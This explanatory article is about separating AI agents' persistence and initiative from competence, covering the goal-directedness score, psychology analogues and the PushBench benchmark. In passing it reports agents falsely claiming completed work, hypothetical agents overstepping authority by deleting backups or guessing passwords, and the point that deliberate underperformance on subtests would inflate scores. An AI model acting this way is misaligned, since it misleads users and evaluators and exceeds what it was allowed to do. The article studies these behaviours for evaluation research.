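# Measuring initiative and persistence in AI agents separately from competence

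## What are competence, persistence and initiative, and why does one score mix them?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a database, and using the results to choose its next action. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Companies and researchers measure agents by giving them a set of tasks and reporting the share each agent solves. This success rate helps people choose an agent, but it is much less useful for explaining why one failed, since the agent may have lacked the ability, dropped a task it could have finished, or never begun. Agents also do harm by working too long or doing things nobody asked for, and a success rate may not reflect this harm at all.

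A score also depends on the software around the model, called the harness, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions and contains the rules for ending the work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt, including every action and every response from the environment. Evaluators usually repeat a task over several runs because a model's behaviour varies between them. They also check the outcome, not only what the agent reports. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

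A run also has a budget, which limits the steps, tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) or other resources that the agent may use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the budget among the background conditions of an evaluation, along with the tools and the settings. A run that hits its limit and a run in which the agent gives up can both appear in the results as the same failure. The harness can also change the agent's tendency to give up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed what Anthropic calls "context anxiety", wrapping up early as its working memory filled. Summarising the earlier work to free space did not stop this. The model did well on long tasks only after the engineers had the harness start it afresh with a handover note.

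### Competence and propensity

Competence, or capability, is what an agent can reliably do when it tries. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain why "when it tries" is the most important part of this definition. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability while he is distracted or the light is bad, so a poor performance does not prove that the competence is missing. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the request, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

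In the paper's limited sense, a model "tries" to do something when aiming at that thing is the best explanation of its output. In the paper's behavioural test for this, the evaluator changes a detail that matters to the task and checks that the output changes, then changes a detail that does not matter and checks that the output stays the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also have written 57 for 24 plus 34, so the answer is no evidence that it can add.

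To measure a capability, Harding and Sharadin would ask a model many questions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and look at how reliably it succeeds on the rest. They warn that a handful of attempts on a narrow range of questions is weak evidence, and they recommend reporting the propensity to try separately when people care about how often a model will do something. The philosopher Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, describes the share of failures among tries as perhaps the most natural measure of how fallible an ability is, then examines that measure critically. With agents, it is not obvious whether an evaluator should keep or discard a run in which the agent tries for forty steps and then gives up. Harding and Sharadin leave open how to test for trying in systems that contain a language model as one component.

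Propensity is what an agent tends to do in a given kind of situation, as distinct from what it can do. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of their answers, and the models then produce hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training changes how often the model tries but mostly leaves the ability in place, since a suitably worded prompt can bring the behaviour back. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, quotes a shorter version of the distinction from the safety organisation Apollo Research, in which a capability evaluation measures whether a model "can" do something and a propensity evaluation measures whether it "wants" to. The document itself describes propensity in terms of which behaviours a model prioritises and makes no claim about motives.

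Many scores that are treated as measures of propensity depend heavily on ability. The same document gives the example of honesty. If evaluators count true statements, a model that learns more facts will score higher even though its tendency to say what it believes has not changed. Tests of ability have the reverse problem, since a drop in effort looks like a drop in skill.

### Too little and too much

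Persistence and initiative are both propensities. Persistence is the tendency to keep working towards a goal when the task is long or difficult, or when attempts fail. Initiative is the tendency to take actions that no one asked for. For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a program that crashes on start-up. The agent shows persistence if it looks for another cause after its first repair fails. It shows initiative if it notices that the program's backup routine is also broken and tells the user. An agent could easily have one trait without the other. It might work on the crash for hours and never mention the backups.

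An agent can have too little or too much of either persistence or initiative. If it gives up on the crash with two obvious causes still unchecked, it has stopped prematurely, because the work was unfinished and useful steps remained. If the repair needs a password that only the user holds, an agent that sees the program refuse access and continues for another two hundred steps is over-persistent, because its own observations already show that it cannot finish without outside help. An agent with too little initiative doesn't mention the broken backups, while one with too much rewrites the backup routine and deletes the old copies to make room. The latter is an overeager action, because it serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent that starts guessing the missing password shows both tendencies, since it is persisting with its task and doing something nobody permitted.

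An evaluation that tests for only one of these errors will reward the opposite one. Anthropic therefore advises developers to include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. In its example, a developer who only checks that an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for everything.

### Two agents with the same score

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, attempt the same 300 tasks. A abandons 100 and solves 180 of the other 200, a success rate of 90%. B abandons none and solves 180 of the 300. Both score 60%. A's score is the product of the share of tasks it stays with (two thirds) and the share of those it solves (90%), but nobody could recover these two factors from the score alone.

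Excluding the abandoned runs gives a fair comparison of competence if A quits at random, for example because a fault in the harness ends every third run. With those runs excluded, A's success rate is 90% and B's is 60%, so A looks much more competent. But if A quits mainly the tasks it would have failed, the 90% overstates its competence. If A would have solved a share q of the 100 abandoned tasks had it carried on, its success rate without quitting would be 60% plus one third of q.

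| Share of the abandoned tasks that A would have solved (q) | A's success rate if it never quit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

The corrected figure of 90% appears only in the bottom row, where the abandoned tasks are no harder for A than the others. In the top row, A is exactly as competent as B. The two agents may even have solved the same 180 tasks. B would then also score 90% on the 200 tasks that A did not abandon, and A would appear better only because its average leaves out the hard tasks.

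The 300 results don't determine q, but the right response to A depends on it. If q is 90%, a harness that sends A back to work whenever it quits would raise its score to 90%. If q is zero, the same harness would only use more of the budget, and quitting was good judgement because A got the same results as B with less work. Evidence about q has to come from elsewhere, such as making A continue or separately measuring how hard the abandoned tasks are for it. Making A continue is an imperfect test, because an instruction to carry on may also hint that the task has a solution.

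The example is artificial, but real systems with similar total scores can also differ greatly in their abilities and biases. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) shows this by estimating several of a system's abilities and biases at once from its pattern of results across tasks with known demands.

### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have long faced this problem, since a person's test result also depends on how hard the person works. One of their solutions is to hand out anagrams, some of them unsolvable, and time how long each participant keeps trying. Everyone fails the unsolvable ones and nobody can finish them early by being clever, so a longer time should mean more persistence.

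In practice, ability still affects measures of persistence. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, a 2016 study, researchers gave 116 participants several solvable anagrams and one unsolvable one, and timed how long each person spent on the first anagram they could not solve. The average was just under six minutes. But only 44 participants had solved all the solvable anagrams, so the other 72 were timed on one that had an answer. The label "unsolvable" can also be wrong. Aspinwall and Richter (1999) used "ocesh" as an unsolvable anagram in *Optimism and self-mastery predict more rapid disengagement from unsolvable tasks*. In a note to their published list of anagrams, they ask other researchers not to use it for the time being, because someone had pointed out that it spells "chose". None of their own participants had found the word. Agent evaluators face the opposite problem, because a task they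 assume is solvable may not be. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually broken.

Persistence scores also tend to rise with intelligence. *Does Intelligence Buffer or Amplify Personality Effects?*, an experiment that deliberately frustrated its participants, found a correlation of 0.21 between the two, and almost none between persistence and conscientiousness. The correlation with intelligence has at least two possible explanations. The scores may partly measure skill, or abler people may really persist more because experience has taught them that effort brings results. If the second is true, even a perfect measure of persistence would correlate with ability, so the correlation alone can't show that a measure is contaminated by skill.

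Spending a long time on a hopeless task doesn't deserve praise either. Aspinwall and Richter found that people with more optimism and a stronger sense of mastery gave up on unsolvable tasks sooner when they had something else to turn to. The experiment in *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* is designed around the same concern, that passivity may be a sensible reaction to an impossible task. Every anagram has a solution, but on most trials the time limit is too short for anyone to find it. The experimenters occasionally lift the limit without warning, and how quickly a participant then solves the anagram indicates whether they are still trying after repeated failures.

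Määttänen, Makkonen and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans*, held difficulty constant more directly. They gave 54 people six unpleasant tasks, one of which was squeezing a hand grip for as long as possible. They first measured each person's maximum strength and then picked one of five grips to match it. As intended, strength no longer predicted how long people held on. Performance was moderately correlated across the six tasks, and two common factors explained 37.3% of the total variation. This is some evidence for a general tendency to persist, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

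Animal researchers rely on the progressive-ratio task, in which each reward requires more work than the last. In *Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons*, a mouse pressed a lever once for its first sugar pellet, twice for the second, then 4, 6 and 9 times, up to 118 presses for the sixteenth. The session ended when the mouse had gone twenty minutes without a reward, and its break point was the last requirement it had met. The action and the reward stay the same, and only the number of presses required goes up. A rat may also stop because it is full. *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use* checked for this by following every session with fifteen minutes in which each press earned a pellet. The rats' pressing rates then did not differ between groups or reward sizes, so fullness could not explain the differences in break point.

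Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, warn against reading the break point as pure motivation, since it falls if the experimenter merely raises the lever. They also describe a maze experiment that separates what a rat can do from what it chooses to do. One arm of the maze holds four pellets behind a barrier, and the other holds two pellets in the open. Rats with depleted dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, choose the barrier less often than before and take the two easy pellets more often. When the open arm is empty, rats with the same depletion climb the barrier and eat, which shows that they could still climb and that the depletion had changed their choice.

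Educational testing comes closest to the case of agent A. Students who have nothing at stake in a test often click an answer before they could have read the question. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, describe the usual remedy, which is to set a minimum time for each question and treat any faster answer as a rapid guess. A student's response-time effort is the share of questions answered above the minimum time, and one common rule accepts a student as engaged if that share exceeds 0.9. A widely used scoring model holds effort roughly constant after the test by coding each rapid guess as missing and estimating ability only from answers that took some effort.

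Coding guesses as missing amounts to dividing out the abandoned runs, and it rests on the same assumption, that the guesses occur at random. But Welling and colleagues report that weaker students guess more, and that students guess more on harder questions. *The Effects of Personalized Nudges on Cognitively Disengaged Student Behavior* suggests this may be because students glance at a question, estimate how hard it is and how much work it would take, and only then decide whether to try. The correction is still worth making, because in Welling and colleagues' simulations, the models that removed individual rapid guesses recovered differences between groups better than either a model that made no adjustment or one that only recorded each student's overall effort.

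These measures can also mislead when applied to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used a task much like the progressive ratio, in which a model could measure a wooden block repeatedly for ever smaller gains in accuracy. The paper reports that a model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same output, so a high count of measurements may reflect a loop more than persistence.

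### Ways of separating the causes

Evaluators have developed several ways to separate these traits from competence. Everitt and colleagues measure a model's skill at the parts of a job, then compare its result on the whole job with what that skill would allow. They turn this comparison into a score for goal-directedness, the degree to which an agent uses its abilities towards the goal the user set. Others build long jobs from steps so easy that an agent hardly ever fails one in isolation, so a breakdown is unlikely to come from lack of skill at a single step. To estimate what an agent would have achieved by continuing, evaluators vary its budget or send it back to work after it has stopped. To study setbacks, they inject a fault at a known point and record what the agent does next. They also set tasks that no agent can finish without help, and check whether the agent recognises this and stops.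 To measure initiative, they withhold an instruction and watch what the agent starts unasked, including things it had no permission to do. Some researchers use statistical models that put tendencies and situations on common scales, and estimate the tendencies from behaviour across many cases.

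## How much of its ability does an agent use?

An agent that stacks toy blocks into a short tower may be bad at judging their heights, or it may have measured each block only once before building. In April 2025 Everitt and colleagues proposed a score for goal-directedness meant to tell these cases apart. It compares a model's result with that of a simulated agent that has the same skills and uses them fully. Earlier definitions had often equated goal-directedness with success at the task.

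### The formula

The score, GD, compares three average returns. A return is the total reward an agent collects on a task, in this case the height of a tower.

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-ability return − random return)

The random return is what an agent would get by acting at random, and the full-ability return comes from the simulation. A GD of 1 means the agent did as well as its skills allowed, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance. An agent that does worse than chance scores below 0. A score above 1 would mean the evaluators had underestimated the agent's skills.

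Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can by stacking two of four blocks, which are 8.0, 8.5, 9.0 and 9.5 centimetres high. The tallest possible tower is 18.5 centimetres, and a tower of two blocks picked at random averages 17.5. Four hypothetical agents might do as follows.

| Agent | Average tower built | Tower its skills would allow | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 17.9 cm | 18.3 cm | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.50 |
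| Q | 17.9 cm | 17.9 cm | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.00 |
| R | 18.1 cm | 18.3 cm | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |
| S | 17.3 cm | 18.3 cm | −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25 |

Agents P and Q build equally tall towers. Q judges height poorly, so its tower is the best it can do, while P achieves only half of the improvement over chance that its skills allow. Agent R builds a taller tower than Q but scores lower because it uses less of its ability.

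An error of two millimetres in estimating P's full ability changes its effort score considerably. The score drops to 0.40 if P's skills would have allowed 18.5 centimetres, and rises to 0.67 if they would have allowed only 18.1.

### Simulating full ability

All the tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that the agent handles by typing commands such as "measure", "pick up" and "stack". Each block has a random height between 5 and 10 centimetres. In the first task, Information Gathering, the agent must build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights. It can measure any block, but every reading has noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The agent is told about the noise and that repeated measurements help, and is given no limit on how many it can take.

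A single reading of a 9-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.9 centimetres, which is more than the difference between many of the blocks. Averaging five readings reduces the typical error to about 0.4 centimetres.

To find out how well a model can measure, the evaluators gave it a separate task, Height Estimation, in which it only had to determine the height of one block. They recorded the error in each estimate. The simulation takes the true block heights from one of the model's real runs, such as the four blocks above. For each block, it draws one of the recorded errors at random and adds it to the true height. If the errors are +0.3, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1, the blocks appear to be 8.3, 8.9, 8.7 and 9.6 centimetres high. The simulated agent picks the two that look tallest. Their true heights are 8.5 and 9.5, so its return is 18.0, half a centimetre short of the best tower. The simulation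 also records the height of a tower made from two random blocks and the height of the tower that the model really built. It repeats these steps 10,000 times, and the averages are the three returns in the formula.

Because the simulated agent makes the model's own typical errors, GD does not penalise a model for unlucky readings. But the simulated agent never misreads its own estimates or stacks the wrong block, so a real model that measured carefully and then compared the numbers wrongly would lose points for a lapse of skill. A reader quoted in *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the method, was puzzled that Information Gathering seems to have only one subtask. The omission probably matters little, since the stronger models made almost no mistakes even when choosing between whole arrangements of blocks.

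### The other three tasks

In Cognitive Effort, the agent knows the height of every block and only has to state how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. Five blocks allow fifteen different divisions, and the number roughly doubles with each additional block, so finding a good answer takes some patience. Everitt and colleagues tested three skills separately. They repeatedly asked the model for another possible division to see how many it could list. They gave it a division and had it calculate the height of the lower tower. They also showed it a list of divisions with their heights and asked for the best. The simulated agent considers as many random divisions as the model managed to list, evaluates each with an error of the model's usual size, and then chooses as reliably as the model did.

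In the Plan and Execute task, the agent must also build the towers. To make this harder, the environment replaces 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of the status updates. In the extra skill test, the agent builds a particular pair of towers under the same disturbances, and the evaluators count how many blocks would have to change towers to correct the result. The Combined task also hides the block heights, so the agent has to measure, plan and build.

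### What the eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and two Claude models (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet) in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask from 30 random starting points, with three, four and five blocks.

They left out runs in which a model had not finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones. The agent may well have used its abilities poorly in these runs, so leaving them out could overstate how well the smaller models use theirs.

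Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Which larger task it was made little difference. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and three of the readings exceeded 10 centimetres, the maximum height of a block. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took no more measurements and built a suboptimal tower.

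Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another run, on Information Gathering with four blocks, the same model measured every block once, then remeasured only the two that looked tallest, taking four readings of each. It built the best possible tower. An agent that wants the tallest pair doesn't need the exact height of an obviously short block, though in Height Estimation the task is to find exact heights. A low measurement count alone therefore can't show that an agent is slacking. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and point out that most models took fewer measurements and also arranged the blocks less well than they could have. GD avoids this problem because it depends only on the final tower.

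GD also differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built about as well within the larger task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were almost perfect in the building test but no better than the others at the whole task. Part of this difference follows from the formula, since a more skilled model needs a higher return for the same GD. Overestimating a model's skill therefore lowers its measured GD.

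The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But the tasks overlap considerably. Plan and Execute includes all of Cognitive Effort, and the Combined task requires the skills of the other three, so some agreement was to be expected. Similar rankings across unrelated settings would be more convincing, and the paper calls for tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

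### The falling tower and repeated measurements

Two further checks did not rely on the simulation. In the falling-tower test, an agent has the long but easy task of stacking fifteen blocks. The tower collapses at a height fixed in advance. The agent is told that strong wind was the cause, and it can start over or stop. In one published run, an earlier version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, concluded that a tower might not be feasible in such wind, and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at eleven blocks, started again and stacked all fifteen. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher GD also built higher towers on average.

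The second attempt takes the same skill as the first, so stopping is good evidence that the agent didn't lack ability. It is weaker evidence of low persistence. According to the message, the wind is making construction very difficult, and an agent that believes the next tower will fall too has a reason to stop. In the run above, the second tower stood, but the agent couldn't have known beforehand that it would.

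The other check, modelled on the progressive-ratio task, counted how many readings a model took in Height Estimation before it submitted an answer. The median count again followed the GD ranking, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean followed it much less clearly, because loops inflated the counts of some weaker models.

### Motivating prompts

If part of the shortfall is a lack of effort, encouragement should reduce it. Everitt and colleagues tested this on Information Gathering by adding either "really go for it" or a remark that the answer didn't matter to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions. Encouragement improved the towers and discouragement made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. "Really go for it" contains no information about blocks, so an improvement is direct evidence of unused ability, independent of any simulation. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its simulated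 full ability, which is a little surprising because it was one of the two highest scorers.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, tasks such as coding, summarising and creative writing, each preceded by one of ten short passages. One passage promised a reward of $1,000, and another called the task too difficult and the model's effort pointless. A separate language model graded the answers. The discouraging passages reliably reduced effort, quality and length in all five models. The encouraging ones had mixed effects, improving answers only for some combinations of model and passage.

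In these tests it was easier to make a model do less than to make it do more, whereas both of Everitt and colleagues' prompts had the intended effect. A drop in effort is hard to interpret, because a model told "there is no point in trying hard" may be treating that as an instruction. A prompt that fails to improve a result doesn't prove that the model was already at its limit, because a different prompt might draw out unused ability.

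### Do the subtasks measure full ability?

GD treats a model's result on a subtask as its ability, which is correct only if the model uses all its skill there. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model comes closer to doing so on a small task than on a large one. They argue that otherwise all the models would have been fully goal-directed, or the length of the conversation would have explained the drop.

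They tested the effect of length on the Gemini models by leading them through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The model estimated the height of block a, then block b and so on, and only then was told to build. The conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task, yet the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length is not the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the main exception and did worse in longer conversations in some settings.

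Models often seem to put less effort into the larger task, but that doesn't mean they put full effort into the small one. In a published run of Height Estimation, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and submitted their average. Three readings leave a typical error of about 6% of the height, five leave 4.5%, and a hundred would leave 1%. The model was free to take a hundred, so its recorded "ability" is the accuracy at which it chose to stop. The falling-tower section of the same paper's method uses the choice of when to stop as a measure of goal-directedness.

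A model that is equally careless in both settings would therefore get a GD of 1. For the same reason, a model that deliberately underperformed on the subtasks would look more goal-directed than it is. To reduce the problem, evaluators could require models to take a large, fixed number of readings in the skill test and use the resulting accuracy as the measure of ability. GD scores would then probably fall, since the models would have to match a higher standard.

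The opposite error is also possible, because a longer task can give an agent time to notice an earlier mistake, and some agents might try harder when working toward the larger goal. Everitt and colleagues adjusted the wording and format of the skill tests to limit these effects.

### Can the agent put the parts together?

A model can also have low GD because it doesn't know how to combine the subtasks, a skill that none of them tests. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before deciding how to stack them. But in the three tasks that involve dividing blocks between two towers, the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

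In the single-conversation test, the evaluators took the model through each measurement in turn, so they also did its planning for it. The improvement could mean that the model tried harder at each small job, or that it no longer had to work out what to do next. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure again, but didn't, is better evidence that effort was the problem, because the model had evidently thought of measuring again.

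Elsewhere, combining skills is often a difficulty of its own. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gave mathematics problems to six small models and supplied the answers to the early steps one at a time until each model succeeded. In one example, a model has to work out what Janet earns from selling her eggs. It fails when given the number of eggs she uses each day, but does the final multiplication correctly when also given the number left to sell. The model could multiply, but it couldn't do the subtraction and the multiplication together. The problem is only a few lines long, so a lack of persistence is an unlikely explanation. An and colleagues warn that testing skills one by one may overestimate how well a model will do on the whole task, and GD takes its full-ability figure from such tests. However, the models had between two and eight billion parameters, and stronger models may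 combine simple steps much more easily.

Stronger models still complete a larger share of subtasks than of whole tasks. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of healthcare administration tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the subtasks in its best reported setting but only 51.9% of the tasks. Chance alone could produce this gap, even if the agent never reduced its effort partway through a task. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently 89.7% of the time, the agent would complete 52% of the tasks. Everitt and colleagues' simulation is useful because it includes such ordinary errors in the expected result before anyone draws conclusions about effort.

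Some researchers compare what an agent knows with what it does at the same moment, so they don't need a separate skill test. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model Gemma2 27B had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The researchers asked it to write out a standard rule that gives extra credit to rarely tried options, calculate the values, and then act on them. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to act accordingly. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap".

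Such a gap can have causes other than a lack of effort. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that it was the largest source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model. According to the paper, the gap arose because some systems failed to combine the facts they had, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next sub-goal. On household tasks in a text simulation, one fast model understood the current situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its result by 16 points, and no amount of additional facts raised it as much. That model seems to have lacked a plan, but a GD score would have counted the loss against its goal-directedness.

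*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated what agents in simple grid worlds "believed" about their surroundings, partly from the models' internal activity, and found that this information was often more reliable than the resulting actions. The paper states that these measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. GD has the same limitation, since it measures how much of the expected result is missing but doesn't identify the reason.

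### Habits that compete with the goal

Developers train models to be generally useful, which can include keeping answers short and finishing promptly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this training may conflict with measuring blocks very precisely. They don't regard this as a flaw, since people and animals also weigh a given goal against others, such as saving energy. On this view, GD measures how far an agent pursues the stated goal after all its other tendencies have had their effect.

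This is reasonable for predicting what an agent will do, but less helpful for deciding how to change it. A model that measures each block once may be avoiding extra steps, which is often right when a user pays for each one. In the blocks task, measurements carry no penalty and the model is told there is no limit, but a trained habit of avoiding extra steps may persist.

A small experiment shows how strong such habits can be. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. When the request also told it to be as detailed and lengthy as possible, it wrote 988, so it could clearly produce the length. However, Ma and Liu also raised the setting that controls randomness for the second request, so the added instruction may not explain the whole increase. When they asked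 for a list of eight challenges, the detailed version was slightly shorter than the default one.

Training can have a similar effect on the search for information, where the Blocksworld models did worst. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment an agent discovers when it has no task. The average coverage of one small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded completing tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) quizzed agents about their environments and similarly concluded that agents learn to finish with as few interactions as possible, and so miss details they need for a deeper understanding.

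*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models did worse than simple search strategies at every budget tested. In one task, models had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. They often settled on a local peak early and used most of their remaining budget searching around it. They didn't refuse to work, since they kept using their budget, but they may have lacked the skill to search widely or had it and not used it. A GD-style comparison would need a separate test of search skill to distinguish these explanations.

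### Newer models

The eight models in the original study are now old, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it acts. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. Nobody appears to have published GD scores for later models.

The original tasks would probably be of little use for this anyway. According to *GDM paper*, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored above 95% and even GPT-4 scored above 70%, which leaves almost no room to show that a newer model is more goal-directed. The method could carry over to harder tasks, but only if they divide cleanly into subtasks and the overall result can be calculated from the results of the parts. Writing a research report or repairing a large program does not obviously qualify. The commentary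 still suggests using the score to check whether other evaluations are getting a model's full performance, since an unexpectedly low GD would be a warning that they are not.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work. It compared the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, with the best possible moves as the model navigated small grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it could reliably combine these steps. It also picked up the key in 17% of runs with no door to open. A score based on effort alone would not explain this detour.

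Arghal and colleagues didn't calculate GD. They showed the model the whole grid at all times, partly because language models, including the leading ones, did badly when they saw only part of it. The models retraced their steps needlessly, and the researchers could not easily tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness. Showing the whole grid makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the need to gather information, which is where Everitt and colleagues found the largest shortfall.

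## Does an agent finish a long job made of easy steps?

The goal-directedness score is only as accurate as its estimate of an agent's skill. A long job made of easy steps mostly removes the need for that estimate. An agent that can find one test file in a software project can presumably find fifty, so if it stops at thirty, it probably didn't stop for lack of skill.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark built on this idea. Each task requires N distinct items or small pieces of work, which a verifier program checks and counts independently of what the agent claims. The benchmark tests whether the agent keeps working until the verifier has accepted N units, a property the paper calls quantitative goal persistence.

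### How the verifier keeps score

The valid count is the number of different submissions that the verifier accepts. A run succeeds if this count reaches N within the budget, whatever the agent writes in its last message.

A false completion is a final message claiming the job is done while the valid count is still below N. PushBench limits premature stopping to the other early exits, in which the agent ends the run without claiming success or stops to ask the user a question. Repeated work means submitting the same item again, or retrying a unit without making progress. The reported-count error is the difference between the agent's own count and the valid count, divided by N.

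Suppose an agent has to find 50 test files. It submits 60 identifiers, 12 of which are duplicates, and the verifier accepts 40 of the other 48. The agent then reports finding all 50. Its valid count is 40, its duplicate rate is 12/60 = 0.2, its reported-count error is 10/50 = 0.2, and the run is a false completion.

A rejected submission uses up some of the budget but doesn't ruin the run. In a job where every step has to be right, small errors compound, as in the healthcare administration tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. If the errors are independent, its chance of a flawless run falls to one half after H steps, where

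H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, H is about 69, so even this model would fail most hundred-step chains. PushBench largely avoids this problem because an agent can make up for a mistake by finding another item.

### Retrieval tasks and work units

In the 36 retrieval tasks, the agent searches snapshots of three Python projects (Requests, pytest and Flask) for items that match a description and submits their identifiers. Nine tasks are set at each target of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items, with budgets of 30, 60, 100 and 180 steps respectively. An agent can submit several items in one step, so the budgets are less tight than they look.

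The other family consists of small chores, such as checking a field in a data file, repairing a file's metadata or answering a question about whether records are consistent. For each unit, the agent has to inspect the material, produce an answer or an edit, run the checker and submit the result. The targets are 3, 5, 10 and 20 units, with budgets of 30, 50, 90 and 160 steps respectively, or eight to ten steps per unit. There are six backlogs at each target.

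Cai and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on two simple harnesses, Native and one built with the agent framework LangGraph. They varied the controller, the part of the harness that carries out the model's actions. The standard version carries out every action. A second version blocks any attempt to finish, or to ask the user, before the count reaches N, and tells the model it has not met the target.

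The third version also tracks progress. On retrieval tasks, it records what the agent has submitted and which pages of search results it has seen. It drops duplicates and turns a repeated search into a request for the next unseen page. On work units, it keeps a list of pending units and directs the agent to the next one, or to the checker if the agent has made an edit and not checked it.

### What the controllers changed

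The results for gpt-5.4, the strongest of the three models, were as follows.

| Tasks and harness | Standard | Blocks early finishing | Also tracks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Native | 11 of 36 (30.6%) | 17 of 36 (47.2%) | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |
| Retrieval, LangGraph | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |
| Work units, Native | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Work units, LangGraph | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 (25%) |

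On LangGraph, 21 of the 36 standard retrieval runs ended in premature stopping, but blocking the exits produced only two more successes. That puts q, the share of abandoned tasks that the agent would have solved by carrying on, at roughly a tenth. The estimate is crude, because the blocked runs were fresh attempts and the controller's message gave the agent information it didn't have before. On Native, blocking the exits produced six more successes, so the early exits mattered more there.

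The agents that kept going mostly repeated earlier submissions. On LangGraph, at least two thirds of gpt-5.4's submissions in the standard runs were duplicates. The weakest model, gpt-4.1-mini, never stopped early on the same harness, but around nine in ten of its submissions were repeats, and it completed 3 of the 36 tasks. A measure of persistence based on how long an agent keeps going would have ranked it above gpt-5.4.

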